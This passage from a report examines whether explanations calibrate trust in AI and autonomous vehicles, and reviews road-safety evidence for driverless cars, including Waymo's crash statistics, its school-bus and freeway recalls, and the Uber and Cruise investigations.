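*Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021) describes trust as calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Too much trust leads people to use a system for things it can't handle, and too little leads them to use it less than they should. Researchers can't distinguish these cases from a questionnaire alone, because a trust rating of 5 out of 7 might be too high for one car and too low for another. To interpret the rating, they also need to know how well each car drives.

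### What trust ratings show

*Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies and found a weak correlation, about 0.2, between how explainable a system was and how much people trusted it. Squaring the correlation gives 0.04, so differences in explainability would account for about 4% of the variation in trust. Sixty of the studies measured trust with surveys and questionnaires, and the rest used methods such as interviews and observation.

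An experiment that Atf and Lewis describe shows why we can't conclude much from the correlation. Ayoub and colleagues tested a system that judged whether claims were true, and explanations raised people's trust in its judgements more for false claims than for true ones. Atf and Lewis see a risk of overreliance in this result, but if the system had correctly labelled those claims as false, people were right to trust it more. We would need to know how often the system was right, which trust ratings don't measure.

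People also give some credit to explanations that contain no information. In a 1978 experiment, Ellen Langer and her colleagues had someone ask to jump the queue for a photocopier. When the request was small, people agreed almost as often if the reason was "because I have to make copies" as they did if it was a real one. In 2019, Malin Eiband and colleagues gave 30 people a software prototype that recommended food, with real explanations, empty ones or none. The empty explanations produced levels of trust similar to those from the real ones. With about ten people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference, but it suggests that a company may be able to raise trust ratings with empty explanations.

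Real explanations can also lower trust. Winikoff tested his contrastive explanations on 104 people recruited online. Participants read about a robot making pancakes and a search-and-rescue drone, each in three situations. One group received full explanations, another received contrastive explanations and a third received none.

People trusted the robot and the drone significantly more, in the statistical sense, with contrastive explanations than with full ones, but neither kind differed reliably from no explanation. On a five-point scale, median trust in the robot was 3.5 with contrastive explanations and 3.33 with none. For the drone, the medians were 3.67 and 3.5. With full explanations, median trust was no higher than 3.17 for either system. In two of the six situations, people who got no explanation were also more confident that the system had acted correctly than people who got the full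 one. Winikoff suspects that long or complicated explanations put people off.

Winikoff regards both systems as trustworthy, so he counts lower trust as a drawback. For the same reason, the experiment doesn't test whether either kind of explanation helps people notice a mistake. The experiment also gives some idea of how unsteady trust ratings are. Winikoff measured trust with a single question after each situation and a longer set of questions after each system. Of the 131 people who passed the attention checks, he excluded 27 because their two ratings for a system differed by at least 2 points out of 10.

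### Explanations in the car

Driving simulators let researchers observe what people do as well as what they say. In 2015 Jeamin Koo and colleagues put 64 people in a simulated car that could brake on its own. Before it braked, some drivers heard what the car was about to do ("The car is braking"), some heard why ("Obstacle ahead"), some heard both and some heard neither.

Drivers who heard only what the car was doing drove poorly. Those who heard only the reason for its action drove better, and drivers liked this message best. Those who heard both drove most safely but had more negative feelings about the message, so a designer who relied on a satisfaction survey would not have chosen the safest message.

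The timing of an explanation also matters. Na Du and colleagues (2019) had 32 people each ride in a simulated automated car under four conditions: no explanation, an explanation before the car acted, an explanation afterwards, and an explanation followed by a chance to approve or reject the action. People reported more trust in the car and a stronger preference for it when the explanation came before the action. Their anxiety and mental workload did not differ. Neither Koo's team nor Du's set out to test what people do when the car makes a mistake.

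Robert Kaufman and colleagues instead gave people mistaken explanations of competent driving. In the experiment behind *What Did My Car Say?* (2024), 232 people watched simulated drives and heard explanations that were accurate, somewhat wrong or badly wrong. The driving itself was the same in every condition. Kaufman's thesis, *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025), gives the average ratings:

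| Explanations | Confidence in the car's driving | Preference for relying on the car |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5.16 | 3.65 |
| Some error | 3.68 | 2.43 |
| High error | 2.84 | 1.60 |

So people judged the driving to be worse because the commentary was worse. Whether this was a mistake depends on how the commentary is produced. If the car says "slowing for a cyclist" when there is no cyclist, and the words reflect what its software perceived, the passenger has good reason to worry about its perception. If a separate program writes the sentences, she has learned only that this program describes the driving badly. She can't tell which is true from the sentence alone, so she can't respond appropriately unless somebody has checked that the explanations are faithful to what the software perceived.

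Difficult driving scenes also reduced people's comfort and willingness to rely on the car, and did so more when the explanations contained some errors than when they were accurate. This seems reasonable, since a wrong explanation is more worrying at a crowded junction than on an empty road.

A newer experiment asked when the car should speak at all. Hamid, Li and Liang (2026), in *When2Talk*, put 41 people in the passenger seat of a virtual self-driving car. In one version, the car spoke at all six events in the ride, such as a pedestrian crossing or a blocked drop-off point. In the other, it spoke at once for an approaching emergency vehicle, waited 20 seconds for two events, and stayed silent for the remaining three. On a scale from 1 to 7, the results were:

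| Average rating | Speaks at every event | Speaks selectively |
|---|---|---|
| Interruption | 3.71 | 2.14 |
| Usefulness | 4.51 | 3.71 |
| Appropriateness of the communication | 4.50 | 5.09 |
| Trust in the decision to speak or not | 4.95 | 4.96 |

The trust scores matched, but passengers differed in which version they preferred. Those who already trusted automated cars tended to prefer the selective version, while those who didn't were more favourable to the car that kept talking. One participant objected that silence "removes useful evidence that the system detected the event". The messages in this simulator provided no such evidence, because they were recordings that the researchers had tied to scripted events. On a real road, a message would be evidence only if it depended on what the car had detected.

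Ratings in the emergency-vehicle scene are another reason for caution about questionnaires, because they reflected something besides the message being rated. Both versions played the same message at the same moment, yet people rated it 1.90 for interruption in one version and 2.46 in the other, perhaps because a message stands out more in a quiet car.

### When the advice is wrong

None of these driving experiments shows whether explanations help people catch a system's mistakes. Experiments on decision support, where a person receives a recommendation and makes the final choice, come closer to showing this.

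Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) had people judge whether reviews were positive or negative and answer questions from the American law school admission test. They chose systems about as accurate as the people, so that each had something to contribute. People working with a system did better than either the people or the system alone. Adding explanations didn't increase this advantage, but it made people more likely to accept the system's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

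People may pay more attention when more depends on the answer, or when they are experts. A randomised study by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, published in *JAMA* in 2023, tested this with 457 American hospital clinicians. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Without help, they were right 73.0% of the time.

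Some of the predictions the clinicians saw came from a deliberately biased model, such as one that favoured pneumonia whenever a patient was over 80. Half the clinicians also saw heat maps on the chest X-rays. For the biased model, these maps highlighted areas that had no bearing on the diagnosis, so this group had visible evidence that the model was relying on irrelevant information.

| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
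|---|---|
| Ordinary model, no explanation | +2.9 |
| Ordinary model, with explanation | +4.4 |
| Biased model, no explanation | −11.3 |
| Biased model, with explanation | −9.1 |

The biased model did far more harm than the ordinary one did good. Explanations reduced that harm by only about 2 points, which was not statistically significant. The confidence interval ran from about 3 points worse to 7 points better, so the study doesn't rule out a useful benefit. But most of the harm remained, even though the participants were trained and the explanations should have revealed the bias. This is discouraging for Ferrario and Loi's example of a dermatologist who overrules the system when he sees that it focused on the wrong place.

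Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues have the best evidence that explanations *can* reduce overreliance. In five studies published in 2023, 731 people tried to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. The researchers suggested that people weigh the effort of checking the AI's advice against what they stand to gain from checking it, and then varied both the effort and the gain.

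Overreliance fell when people faced a hard maze and the explanation highlighted the system's route. Following that route is much quicker than solving the maze from scratch, and it reveals any place where the route runs through a wall. People had less to gain from reading the explanation when the maze was easy or the explanation took a lot of work to follow. Paying people more for correct answers also made them rely less on wrong advice.

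This account explains much of the evidence. The heat maps on the X-rays showed clinicians which areas had influenced the model's answer, but clinicians still had to make the diagnosis themselves to know whether that answer was right. When a maze route is highlighted, people can check the answer directly.

By this standard, "slowing for cyclist" is a fairly good explanation. A safety driver can look up and see in a second whether there is a cyclist, though not whether the cyclist is why the car slowed. Missing a pedestrian, the mistake that matters most, is harder to catch this way because the car can't announce a pedestrian it hasn't detected. A driver with a screen of detected pedestrians could notice that one is missing, but only by comparing the screen with the street, which takes about as much work as watching the street.

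### What the pooled results say

Experiments differ in their tasks, people and systems, so several teams have combined them. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) analysed 27 articles on tasks where people choose among set answers. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covered 420 papers on people working with generative AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 74 studies from an earlier review by Vaccaro's team.

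All three report standardised differences, in which 1 means that two averages lie one standard deviation apart.

| Analysis | Comparison | Pooled difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Haag | Advice with explanations, against no advice | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) |
| Haag | Advice with explanations, against advice alone | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | Person with AI, against person alone | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
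| Vaccaro and colleagues | Person with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| Berger and colleagues | Person with AI, explanations and feedback, against the better of the two alone | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |
| Berger and colleagues | Person with AI and explanations but no feedback, against the better of the two alone | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

Haag's difference of 0.52 means that the average person with explained advice does better than about 70% of people with no advice. But most of that difference comes from the advice itself, not the explanations. In Haag's other result, the average person with explained advice does better than about 54% of people who got the same kind of advice without explanations, where 50% would mean no difference.

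Even this small benefit may be an overestimate. The difference was 0.05 and not statistically significant in the studies with the lowest risk of bias, 0.11 in those that raised some concerns, and 0.28 in those with a high risk. Without the high-risk studies, the overall figure drops to 0.07, with an interval that includes zero. The kind of explanation didn't seem to matter much. Haag found no statistically significant difference between feature scores, similar examples and counterfactuals.

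These figures are averages of how well people did, so better reliance in some cases could offset worse reliance in others. For example, an explanation that makes people follow more good advice and more bad advice could leave the average unchanged. Finding out whether explanations help people catch errors still requires looking at the cases where the system was wrong.

In their new analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two, person or AI, working alone. Their earlier review, which covered mostly older kinds of AI, found the same pattern, with a difference of −0.23 from the better of the two. Only 171 of the 1,955 results in the new analysis included a test of the AI alone, so its comparison with the better of the two is based on a small part of the evidence. The invented example also fits this pattern,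 since people with advice got 74 or 71 decisions right and the system alone got 80.

They also found that AI help improved people's performance over working alone by more in studies where the AI's output came with explanations. This is the most favourable pooled result for explanations, but it comes from comparing different studies, and those with explanations may have used better systems or easier tasks. The authors treat the finding as a hypothesis for future experiments. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers for this analysis. The authors checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check.

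Dividing a task between person and AI was associated with better results on both comparisons. This fits Buijsman's recommendations, such as letting software approve clear insurance claims and leaving the rest to employees. It may be better not to ask people to judge each piece of advice if they are poor at it.

Berger and colleagues suggest, more hopefully, that explanations do so little because the typical experiment gives people no chance to learn when to trust the system. Participants made about 30 decisions in one session, without practice, and never learned whether they had been right. Only 10 of the 74 studies told people the correct answers as they went along. People given both explanations and this feedback tended to do better than either person or AI alone, while those given explanations without feedback clearly did worse.

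This makes sense, because a person has to find out when the system was wrong before she can learn that it tends to be wrong when its heat map points at the background. But the positive result comes from only 24 comparisons, its interval includes zero, and none of the studies varied feedback on purpose, so it is more a good idea for an experiment than a finding. Many real jobs also provide poor feedback. A radiologist may learn months later, or never, that she and the system missed a tumour.

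### What carries over to passengers

The decision-support experiments apply fairly directly to a safety driver, or to a remote operator who approves a car's plan. Omeiza and colleagues distinguish such an auxiliary driver, who can take part in the driving, from a passenger, who can't. A passenger in a driverless taxi can't accept or reject a lane change, so the taxi's explanation of it can't make her over-rely on that decision or help her correct it.

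People outside the car do act on its messages. Some designers want driverless cars to tell pedestrians what to do ("Walk") or what the car is doing ("Braking"). Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are eHMIs always helpful?*, tested both kinds of message on 45 people crossing a virtual four-lane street. The messages distracted pedestrians, and sometimes misled them when a car in another lane signalled that it was giving way. "Walk" caused more of these misjudgements than "Braking". A pedestrian may think "Walk" means the whole street is safe to cross, although the message applies only to the car displaying it. Since 35 of the 45 participants worked in transport research or practice, ordinary pedestrians might well do worse.

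A passenger makes fewer decisions, but still chooses whether to get in, call for help during the ride and ride again. Deng and He (2026), in *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis*, interviewed 18 people in China who had made these choices, and took 22 rides themselves. The interviewees were all between 19 and 29 and had been willing to try a robotaxi, so they don't represent people who avoid robotaxis.

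Riders' trust in robotaxis came mostly from things other than explanations. They relaxed after repeated trips without problems. They also mentioned the absence of accident reports in the news, careful driving, and the way companies had opened the service city by city. Several assumed that the government wouldn't allow the cars on the road unless they were good enough. Some trusted the cars less in rain, heavy traffic or crowds of pedestrians, and one said he would not take a robotaxi in those conditions.

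Riders decide when to trust robotaxis for partly sensible reasons. A rider who avoids them in the rain is relying on them selectively, without an explanation from the car. But a passenger learns little from 50 uneventful rides about crashes that happen once in millions of miles. And a rider who trusts a robotaxi because it has a permit is also trusting that the issuer checked the right things.

Riders still wanted explanations, mainly when something unusual happened, such as hard braking or a long stop. The explanations they got were often useless. One rider said her car kept repeating that the traffic was a bit complex. Another sat for perhaps ten or twenty minutes while his robotaxi and an oncoming one each waited for the other to move. His screen correctly showed that there was a car ahead, but this didn't help him.

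One of the researchers' own rides shows how a better explanation might help. The car began driving abnormally slowly, and the researcher panicked and wanted to get out but couldn't see an emergency button. Eventually the researcher found a phone icon on the screen and reached customer service, and a remote safety driver stopped the car. Nobody explained what had happened, then or later. If the car had announced that it was slowing because of a fault and that an operator was taking over, the passenger would have known whether to call. Neither the trust questionnaires nor the decision-support experiments cover this use of explanation.

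A passenger whose car has stopped in a tunnel may find instructions for getting out more useful than an explanation of why it stopped. Deng and He found a safety video that told riders to press an emergency button to open the door, while the sign on the door told them to pull the handle twice.

Explanations aimed at raising trust could also lead operators to make unsafe choices. One rider complained that robotaxi companies suspend service in extreme weather, which he saw as avoiding difficult conditions. Deng and He note that these suspensions might lower users' trust. But if the cars' sensors don't work well enough in a storm, an operator that suspends service deserves that trust.

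## What road records and accident investigations show

One passenger's rides cover too few miles to show how often rare crashes happen, but a company can add up the miles driven by its whole fleet. Anyone who thinks a good record is enough for trust has to say how many miles that record must cover.

### How many miles are enough

Suppose deaths occur independently of one another at a constant rate of r per mile. The chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−rn). To show with confidence C that the true rate is no worse than r, a fleet must drive so far without a death that cars with a rate of r would have only a 1 − C chance of doing the same. Setting e^(−rn) equal to 1 − C and solving for n gives:

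> n = −ln(1 − C) / r

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied this formula to US roads, where human drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. For 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3, so autonomous cars would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that their death rate is no higher. (The limit of 3 in 10,000 for simulated scenes comes from the same formula.) *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the human rate of fatal crashes at between 1.1 and 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014, which would make the requirement 272 million miles at the lower rate and 214 million at the higher one.

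Each death in the record raises the requirement:

| Deaths so far | Miles needed to show a rate no worse than 1.09 per 100 million, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |

A fleet with half the death rate of human drivers would probably fail this test. It would average 1.5 deaths in 275 million miles, with only a 22% chance of having none.

These distances were far beyond the test fleets of 2016, but they are now within reach for Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) puts Waymo's reported total at 170.7 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025 and 200 million in February 2026. If Waymo kept up that pace, it passed 275 million in the summer.

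But the formula assumes a constant rate, so strictly speaking every software update starts a new count. In December 2025 Waymo recalled software because of how its cars behaved around school buses. The recall covered versions released from 20 August up to, but not including, 5 November, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* (2025). The fleet was then driving about 2 million miles a week, or about 22 million miles over those 11 weeks. Even with no deaths, that distance would show only that the rate was below about 14 deaths per 100 million miles, a limit more than 12 times the human rate.

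In practice, nobody restarts the mileage count after an update that changes only how the car parks. But someone has to understand the update to know that the earlier miles still apply.

Companies can get results sooner by counting more common events, such as minor collisions. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) makes this point and adds that a large difference between two drivers takes fewer miles to detect than a small one. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have about 1.5 injury crashes per million miles, so 2 million miles without one would be enough to show that a fleet does no worse. But few minor crashes imply few deaths only if the two go together, as they roughly do for people. A car that avoids minor collisions but sometimes drives into a flooded creek would break that pattern.

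### Waymo's cars and human drivers

The newest peer-reviewed comparison, by Waymo's own researchers, is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025). It covers 56.7 million driverless miles and sorts the crashes into eleven types. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Earlier, at 7.1 million miles, Waymo's researchers had found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes than human drivers have.

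*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, July 2026) is a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers. It is independent of Waymo but has not yet been peer reviewed. The main difficulty was that companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage to the US car-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), while human drivers do not report about half of their crashes to the police. So the researchers read the reports on 736 crashes of automated cars from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one. They answered yes or maybe for 22%. Of these crashes, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars, which had covered about 50 million miles.

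| Crashes | Waymo, number | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo's rate as a fraction of the human rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25 to 0.40) |
| With a non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32) |
| Running into the car ahead | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.37) |
| Hit from behind | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35 to 1.03) |
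| With a pedestrian | 1 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.24 (0.03 to 1.69) |
| With a cyclist | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.19 (0.38 to 3.69) |
| Fatal | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | – |

The first two rows are strong evidence. The rows for pedestrians and cyclists are weak evidence, because they are compatible with Waymo's cars being either much better or clearly worse than human drivers. The zero in the last row is also weak evidence, because human drivers would average about 1.1 fatal crashes over the same distance and would have none about a third of the time.

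Teoh and colleagues admit that sorting crashes by what a reasonable person would report is subjective, but this is unlikely to explain the result. Human drivers would have had about 203 reported crashes in 50 million miles. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 crashes in the sample, and the researchers judged 64 of them reportable. They would have to have wrongly excluded about 139 of the other 308 to eliminate the difference.

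The choice of human benchmark matters more. Waymo's crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% below it in San Francisco. Waymo's own rates in the two cities were closer (1.10 and 1.56 crashes per million miles), but in police reports, human drivers crashed nearly twice as often in Phoenix. Waymo's San Francisco rate was 66% below the human rate in Phoenix. Waymo also had only 25 crashes in San Francisco, so a rough 95% interval for the 35% runs from 4% to 56%. The human figures for San Francisco include Oakland and other places where Waymo wasn't driving.

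The average driver may also be too weak a comparison, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues say that having fewer crashes than humans does not make a car "safe", and Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) criticizes the whole standard. Comparing Waymo with people in newer cars makes little difference. In a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest cars.

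Comparing Waymo with attentive drivers is harder, because it requires an assumption about what an attentive driver would have done. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from between stopped vehicles near her school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo said that the car braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her, and that in its model a fully attentive human "in this same situation" would have hit her at 14 mph (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). That may be true, but a careful driver might have passed the school more slowly at drop-off time and so not have been in the same situation. NHTSA is investigating how the cars are meant to behave near schools.

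The car was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes, which lowers the injury figures because there were fewer people to hurt. This doesn't explain the drop in crashes of all kinds. Having fewer people at risk is arguably a real benefit, unless the empty cars also add traffic.

The results also apply only to the roads and the company in the study. Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways in those years, so the researchers left freeways out of the human figures as well. Other companies don't publish enough mileage data to calculate a crash rate. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types instead, but a company could have an ordinary mix and still crash far too often. In *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, Chen and Shladover (2024) were able to compare two companies in San Francisco, and found that Cruise's driverless cars had a higher crash rate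 than Waymo's.

Within those limits, there is good evidence that Waymo's cars crash less than the average driver on city streets, since studies using police reports and insurance claims agree. But these studies count only crashes, or claims, which mostly follow from crashes. As Streetsblog objects, they omit a car that blocks an ambulance or drives past a school bus unless it hits something.

### The school buses

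All 50 US states require drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and its stop arm out. As a specification, this rule is one of the clearest in traffic law: a vehicle must never pass a stopped school bus that is showing these signals.

In September 2025, an Atlanta television station broadcast a video of a Waymo car breaking the rule against passing a stopped school bus. The car had stopped beside the bus, then drove around its front and past the stop arm while students were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation in October. Waymo's first explanation, quoted in ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*, was that the car had approached from an angle where the bus's lights and stop sign were not visible.

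The school district in Austin, Texas, which has cameras on its buses, had documented 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses when it wrote to the company on 20 November. In one case, a car drove on "while the student was still in the road", according to the letter, which NPR quoted (*Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*, 2025). The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while school buses were running until it had solved the problem. The district told CBS News that Waymo refused (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025). When CBS asked about the federal investigation, Waymo cited its average, a fivefold reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers.

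Waymo filed a recall of more than 3,000 vehicles in December, after finishing an update to their software on 17 November. In the filing, Waymo gave a different cause from the one it had suggested for Atlanta. Its engineers had designed the cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including school buses. The software could classify a car that had stopped for a bus as blocking the bus, and the car could then drive on to clear the path.

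This is the same kind of mistake as in the model-checking example, where a sensible rule about making way for an ambulance overrode a more important one about stopping. It may not explain all the violations, because the recall covers software released from 20 August, but Blad reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded violations since May.

The filing also noted that the cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus. This defence is weaker than it sounds because detection can come too late. Cars have to stop for school buses because a child can step out from where nobody can see her. The car in Santa Monica detected the child as soon as she began to emerge and braked hard, but still hit her.

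The violations continued, and Austin had counted 20 by 1 December and 23 by late January. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but can't impose penalties, opened its own inquiry that month. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports the NTSB's preliminary findings on an incident on 12 January. The car stopped for the bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "Is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

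The car behaved correctly until it followed a human assistant's bad advice. This is the reverse of what researchers study in experiments on overreliance, where people accept a machine's mistakes. A proof about the car's software would probably have assumed that the assistant's answer was correct, just as other proofs assume that the perception software's output is correct. If the stop arm was visible to the car's cameras, its designers could have made the car wait for a second opinion before moving.

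Five other vehicles passed the same bus. In its defence, Waymo said it was confident that its cars did better around school buses than human drivers, and that Austin had once recorded more than 10,000 human violations a year (CBS News, *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*). At that rate, human drivers would commit about 4,200 violations in the 15 weeks or so in which Waymo's cars committed 20. Waymo's cars would have done better only if they made up more than about 1 in 200 of the vehicles that met a stopped bus. In 2024 they drove about 1 in 17,000 of the miles on ordinary roads in the Austin area. The fleet grew a great deal in 2025 and is concentrated in the city, so this doesn't settle the question, but it makes Waymo's confidence hard to share without figures.

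In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the software update had worked. Reuters reported in *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) that most of the incidents NHTSA knew of had occurred after the update. Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March.

Neither a query nor a majority of incidents after the fix proves that the fix failed. Waymo has driven many more miles since the update than it did with the recalled software, so the incident rate could have fallen while the count rose. Outsiders can't check whether it did because NHTSA keeps the total number of incidents confidential, according to the blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) on Bot Mutiny.

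The months without a citation could be good evidence if Waymo published the information needed to interpret them. Waymo says its cars meet thousands of school buses a week. If they met 2,000 a week for 20 school weeks without a violation, the formula for deaths would put the violation rate below about 1 in 13,000 encounters. But violations can go uncited, because someone has to record and report them, and not every bus has a camera.

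Nobody was hurt in any of these incidents, so a count of injuries would have missed them all. That is a serious problem with judging the cars by their average performance. Human drivers break the rule for many unrelated reasons, whereas a fault in Waymo's software is in every car that runs it, and the company knew about this one. Still, an operating record exposed the fault, though it came from a school district that had put cameras on its buses to catch human drivers.

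### Floods, road works and a new competitor

Two further recalls in 2026 concerned hazards that Waymo's cars failed to handle. On 20 April an empty car drove into a flooded road in San Antonio at about 40 mph. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles in May, restricted where they could go in bad weather, and kept its service running while it worked on the software. It then paused the service in six cities after videos showed two of its cars stopped in floodwater in Atlanta, according to the Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety* (2026).

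In April and May, Waymo's cars also drove into closed ramps and construction zones on freeways in Arizona and California. Waymo stopped its freeway rides in May and recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) says the cars returned to freeways in July. On 5 November, three of them entered a closed construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame, and the next day one tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic in San Francisco.

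California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended freeway rides everywhere (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo said that no collision or injury had occurred in the construction zones on Route 101. An analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) shows that Waymo's crash rate per mile is falling.

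The ban is consistent with the falling rate because Waymo built most of its record on city streets. The DMV was concerned with freeway construction sites, where a single mistake at high speed could kill several workers. Narrowing the operational design domain was a reasonable response because it removed the hazard and left the rest of the service running.

The California DMV will lift its ban on Waymo robotaxis on freeways when Waymo supplies evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026). Waymo can't gather this evidence from driverless rides on California's freeways while the ban lasts, so it will have to use simulation, test tracks or cars with safety drivers in other states.

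New companies also start with little record to examine. NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab, a robotaxi, one day after its launch in Austin, when the vehicle had almost no record of public service.

### What investigators needed

Teoh and colleagues say two earlier crashes were enough to damage public confidence and shut down driverless programmes. In 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. In 2023 a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a woman whom a human driver had just knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet.

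The NTSB reported in 2019 that the Uber car had detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the crash. Its software repeatedly reclassified her but never as a pedestrian, because she was not at a crosswalk and the software was not designed to account for people who cross elsewhere. The safety driver was looking at her phone.

To work this out, investigators needed the car's logs, which showed the changing labels. They also needed to know how Uber had designed the software, because the logs could not show why the label "pedestrian" never came up. The result was a full explanation, the kind Bryson had in mind when she praised what people learn after driverless crashes. It came from records and engineers, without heat maps or generated sentences. The safety driver's conduct also mattered, and no explanation of the software would have covered it.

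In the Cruise case, the obstacle was incomplete disclosure. The car stopped after hitting a woman, then dragged her as it tried to pull over. Cruise had the data, but its first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, and it later accepted a consent order over the omission. Regulators could not ask why the car had moved until they knew that it had, so even a perfectly faithful explanation of its decision would not have helped them if Cruise did not share it.

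Whether any of the three engineering methods could have prevented these failures depends on the case:

| Failure | Proof | Testing | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, software fault | Yes, if readable rules make the decision and the specification includes the bus rule | Yes, with a stopped bus that the car thinks it is blocking | Only later ones, by helping engineers find the cause |
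| School bus, assistant's "No" | No, if the proof takes the answer as correct | Perhaps, by testing assistants on videos of buses | No, the question already made clear what the car needed to know |
| Floods and road works | Only for simple limits, such as staying parked during a flood warning | Yes, with realistic water and closed lanes | Little, if the car never recognised the hazard |
| Uber, 2018 | Not for a rule about pedestrians, but perhaps for a rule to brake for anything in the car's path | Yes, with someone crossing away from a crosswalk | Perhaps, if engineers had studied the changing labels in earlier logs |
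| Cruise, 2023 (the dragging) | No, if the proof assumes that the car knows where people are | Only if testers had thought of a person under the car | No |

Testing does best in this table, partly because of hindsight. After a car has driven into a flood, it is obvious that engineers should have tested it with floods. Before that, a flooded road was one of thousands of possible scenes, and the Cruise crash shows how unusual the scene that leads to an accident can be. This is a reason to make companies share their incidents, including those without a collision, so that other companies can test for the same situations.

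## Assurance cases, certification and accountability

A regulator has to decide whether a particular vehicle may carry passengers on a particular road. She may have a proof about one program, test results for another and records from a few months of driving, but none of these is enough to decide on its own. Engineers combine such material in an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. They usually call it a safety case if it concerns only safety. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) divides an assurance case into claims, evidence and an argument that builds up from smaller claims to one top claim.

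### A case for a driverless shuttle

Imagine a shuttle that carries staff and visitors between a hospital and its car park at up to 20 km/h. The top claim is that the shuttle is acceptably safe on this route in daylight without a driver. The operator and the regulator first have to agree on what "acceptably" means, for example that it injures no more people per journey than the minibus it replaces. The case might then rest on four sub-claims:

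| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. The shuttle stops in time if its sensors report a person 12 m ahead | A proof about the braking controller, and brake tests on a wet road |
| 2. The sensors report people by the time they are 12 m away | 3,000 staged crossings with dummies, without a miss |
| 3. The shuttle stops and calls an operator in conditions it can't handle | Tests with heavy rain and deliberately broken sensors |
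| 4. Nothing else on the route makes it more dangerous than the minibus | 10,000 km with an attendant on board, who wrote down every problem |

The proof for the first sub-claim assumes that the shuttle responds within half a second and brakes at 3 m/s². It then needs 7.9 m to stop from 20 km/h. The brake tests check the assumption, and there is some margin, because the shuttle would still stop within 12 m if it braked at only 1.7 m/s².

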